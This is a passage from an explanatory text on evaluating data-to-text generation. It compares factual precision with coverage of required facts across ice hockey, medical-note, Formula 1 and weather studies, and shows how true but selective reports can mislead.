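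Song and colleagues found a real system that made few errors by covering little of the data. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-32B and had each write ice hockey summaries. GPT-5.1 found no errors in the summaries from the version trained on E2E's short restaurant descriptions, but they scored only 2.56 out of 5 for coverage. The version trained on WebNLG scored 3.99 for coverage but made 0.02 errors per summary, so a judge that counted only errors would rank it below the E2E version.

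### Who decides which facts matter

The supported share depends only on what the text states, but measuring coverage also requires a complete list of what the text should state. If a fact is missing from the list, omitting it from the text doesn't lower the coverage score.

For a short input, the whole record can serve as the list, as it does in PARENT's recall and in entailment tests for omissions. In *XQDT*, Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026) trained models to label each fact in the data as correct, incorrect or omitted in the text, and to list any extra facts. In their example, the data contain five facts about Marie Curie. The text gives three correctly, gives her birthplace as Krakow instead of Warsaw, and omits the year she died. It also adds two facts that are not in the data: her move to Paris and her marriage to Pierre Curie. The supported share is 3/(3 + 1 + 2) = 0.50, coverage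 is 3/(3 + 1 + 1) = 0.60, and F1 is 0.55. Of the first two scores, the wrong birthplace lowers both, while the missing year lowers only coverage.

With such a list, a checker finds omissions more easily than additions. On WebNLG texts with artificial errors, a checker based on Qwen3-14B had an F1, which combines the checker's own precision and recall, of 97% for omitted facts and 81% for extra ones. GPT-5.1, prompted without special training, scored 82% for omitted facts and 18% for extra ones. A model can copy an omitted fact from the data but has to formulate an extra one itself. Because the scoring required an exact match, part of the gap comes from differences in wording.

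A game report can't mention everything, so someone has to select the facts that matter. Song and her co-authors had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score coverage from 1 to 5. For short descriptions based on Wikidata, they told the judges to treat every fact as important, and the scores agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's α of 0.74). For the other data, the judges had to decide which facts were important, and α fell to 0.37 for weather forecasts and 0.28 for ice hockey. Even so, both judges ranked the four systems in the same order on ice hockey.

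Written rules can make the selection more consistent. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied medical notes that software writes from recorded consultations. When two models graded the importance of details without a rubric, their agreement was hardly better than chance (a kappa of 0.18). Two models with a written rubric reached 0.66. The two tests used different models and details, so the rubric may not explain the whole improvement. A sports editor could write similar rules that classify the final score as critical, the top scorer as useful and the number of steals as optional.

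A human-written text is a poor substitute for such a list. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes against the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of the two collections, 56% of all discrepancies were missing facts. A system scored against a list built from those notes could leave out the same facts without penalty.

A model can also build the list. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) includes a method in which a model reads background texts and lists the relevant facts that an answer covers or misses. This saves work, but the evaluation then depends on which facts the model selects as relevant.

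### Judges miss omissions when they have no list

Fox and colleagues also tested whether a judge can notice an omission without help. They removed one fact from each of a set of complete medical notes and counted how often a judge scored the faulty note below the complete one. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 50–63%, where guessing would give 50%. For added or altered facts, it was 79–94%. The researchers suggest that a judge can check a suspicious phrase against the transcript, but has nothing specific to look at when a fact is missing.

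Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A single prompt with these instructions flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. A version that checked each fact separately flagged 24.6% and 2.7%. Both methods still missed most of the notes with omissions. Structured data should make this easier, because the record already lists the facts that the model would otherwise have to extract from a conversation.

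*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) looks for omissions without using a judge. It changes one fact in the source and measures how much this lowers the summary's probability under a language model. In the Phoenix game, changing Conley's points from 24 to 30 should make a summary that mentions the 24 much less likely but hardly affect one that leaves Conley out. However, someone has to choose the fact first, and the result depends on how the source is worded.

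### Formula 1 strategy

*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) derives the list of facts from the data by fixed rules. The task is to explain a decision in a Formula 1 race, such as an *undercut*, in which a driver changes tyres before a rival to get ahead. The rules identify pit stops from tyre changes in public timing data, and count an undercut only if the two cars were close on the track. The list for an undercut contains the lap on which each driver stopped, the type of move, whether it worked and how much time the driver gained.

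The collection has 7,253 decisions from 157 races, with prompts in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Santillana tested six models on a sample of 207. A language model extracted the claims from each answer, and a program compared them with the data. Each cell below gives the supported share, then coverage, then F1.

| Model | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.897 / 0.730 / 0.805 | 0.815 / 0.844 / 0.829 |
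| Grok 4.3 | 0.878 / 0.838 / 0.858 | 0.887 / 0.462 / 0.608 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.818 / 0.763 / 0.790 | 0.855 / 0.495 / 0.627 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.861 / 0.528 / 0.654 | 0.886 / 0.511 / 0.648 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.824 / 0.469 / 0.598 | 0.855 / 0.483 / 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.820 / 0.420 / 0.555 | 0.850 / 0.493 / 0.624 |

Grok had the highest supported share in Portuguese, but it covered less than half of the facts and ranked last by F1. It ranked first by F1 in English, though the English figures for Grok and DeepSeek exclude 71 decisions, about a third of the sample, because the hosting platform's content filter blocked them.

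Santillana emphasises Grok's fall to last place in Portuguese, but this depends on very small differences. Grok's supported share was 0.001 above GPT-5.5's, and its F1 was 0.009 below Gemini's. Claude's result is more convincing. Claude had the lowest supported share in Portuguese but the highest F1 by a wide margin, because it covered 84% of the facts.

### Asking for every fact

Asking for more facts did not reliably raise coverage. Santillana gave five of the models, all except Claude, an English prompt that asked for every fact the data supported. Average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47. It rose for Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini but fell for the other three, and Grok's dropped from 0.84 to 0.27.

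Santillana concludes that the original prompt did not cause the low coverage. But it is odd that a model would state a third as many of the listed facts when asked for all of them, and a technical fault that Santillana describes could also produce this drop. When the extraction program exceeded its usage limit, some failed extractions counted as zero, which lowered coverage and briefly reversed a ranking until Santillana rescored the answers. Such failures would not make the remaining claims less accurate, and no model's supported share fell under the new prompt. The result needs repeating before anyone concludes that asking for completeness lowers coverage.

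Santillana also tried a feedback loop in which a program flags claims the data contradict and listed facts that are missing, and the model revises its answer over a few rounds. GPT-5.4 mini's supported share rose from 0.640 to 0.881. Santillana reports that the loop also improves coverage but gives no figure. Some improvement would be unsurprising, because the program flags the same facts that the score counts.

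### Weather forecasts and the limits of the score

The same pattern appeared in weather forecasts based on 150 official US records per language. Each record lists the temperature, wind, chance of precipitation and state of the sky. In English, DeepSeek had the lowest supported share of five models (0.864) but the highest coverage (0.850) and the highest F1 score. Grok had the highest supported share (0.945) but covered only 0.508 of the facts. The main finding, that the two scores can rank systems differently, is therefore not limited to Formula 1.

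There is less evidence that the scores match what readers value. The automatic score correlated at 0.55 with GPT-5.5's verdicts on 120 explanations, and no people judged the texts. The ranking of systems stayed the same when a second language model independently extracted the claims, but this tests only the extraction, not the choice of facts. The supported shares are also uncertain. Gemini's share in English is 0.824 in the main results but 0.901 in a comparison of extraction methods, with no explanation for the difference.

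A system can easily do well on a fixed list of facts. Santillana fine-tuned several small models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on explanations that templates had produced from the same kinds of facts. The models reached an F1 of about 0.98, higher than any of the large models. They had learned to state the facts that count toward the score, and Santillana warns that they may simply be imitating the templates. A hand-written template could get a perfect score in the same way, even if its prose were stilted.

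The list also limits which errors the program can find. In one case, the data mentioned a protected teammate without giving a name. A model wrote that he was Verstappen and that the move had affected the championship. The program had no category for either claim, so it checked neither and gave the answer a supported share of 100%.

### Passages with required cells

Instead of measuring coverage afterwards, a developer can specify what each passage must contain. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DataSpace*, do this to build a test for AI agents that answer questions from databases, documents and videos. They turn some of the tables into long prose documents and need every value to survive:

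1. A program gives each non-empty cell an identifier and divides the table into blocks. Each block repeats the fields that identify the record.
2. A language model writes a passage for each block. The prompt lists the cells that the passage must express, and the model also returns the exact words that express each one.
3. A program compares these words with the data. Codes must match exactly, numbers must have the right unit and precision, and dates can be in different formats. If a cell fails, the model writes the passage again.
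4. A final check confirms that every required cell appears somewhere in the document and that no passage gives a conflicting value.

A table row describes a laboratory test in seven cells. One passage gives the patient, hospital admission and time, and another gives the test code and the result, 151 iu/l. Both passages include the record number, 142456, so a reader can connect them.

The study tests the agents that read these documents, so its results don't show how often the cell check fails. The check also relies on the writing model to point to the right words. If the model pointed to a "151" that belonged to another test, a check that compares only values would accept it.

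An editor could require a game report to include the final score and let the model choose the rest. With SymGen, a program could easily check this by searching the model's response for references to the score fields. The program would still need to confirm that the values appear in the finished text, since the response can use a field only in a condition or calculation.

### True statements that mislead

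A report that misleads through its choice of true facts can score higher than an honest one. Consider this account of the Phoenix game:

> The Suns led the Grizzlies 52–46 at half-time. Isaiah Thomas scored 15 points for the Suns, who have won three of their first five games.

The record supports all three statements, but most readers would conclude that the Suns won. Three of the seven listed facts appear, so coverage is 3/7 and F1 is 0.60. The report "Memphis beat Phoenix 102–91" doesn't mislead readers about the result, but it contains only one listed fact and has an F1 of 0.25.

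Giving important facts more weight can correct this. If the final score counts six times as much as each other fact, the total weight is 12. The honest report then has a coverage of 6/12, and the misleading one 3/12. An editor could also reject any report that leaves out the final score.

Most research on misleading omissions concerns news. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) identifies eight types, including missing background information and missing data for comparison. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) judges whether a short preview misleads readers by comparing it with the full article. With structured data, the text can be compared with the full record in the same way, provided that someone has recognised which facts change the meaning of others. In the brain-scan study, for example, a coverage score would show that a report omitted the BMI-adjusted result only if that result was on the list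 of facts to check.

A report can cover every fact in an incomplete record and still omit something important. It could score 7/7 on the small record without mentioning Courtney Lee, who scored 22 points for Memphis. Readers would probably assume Gasol, with 18, was the team's second-highest scorer. To catch the omission, the editor would have to make the list from the full statistics.
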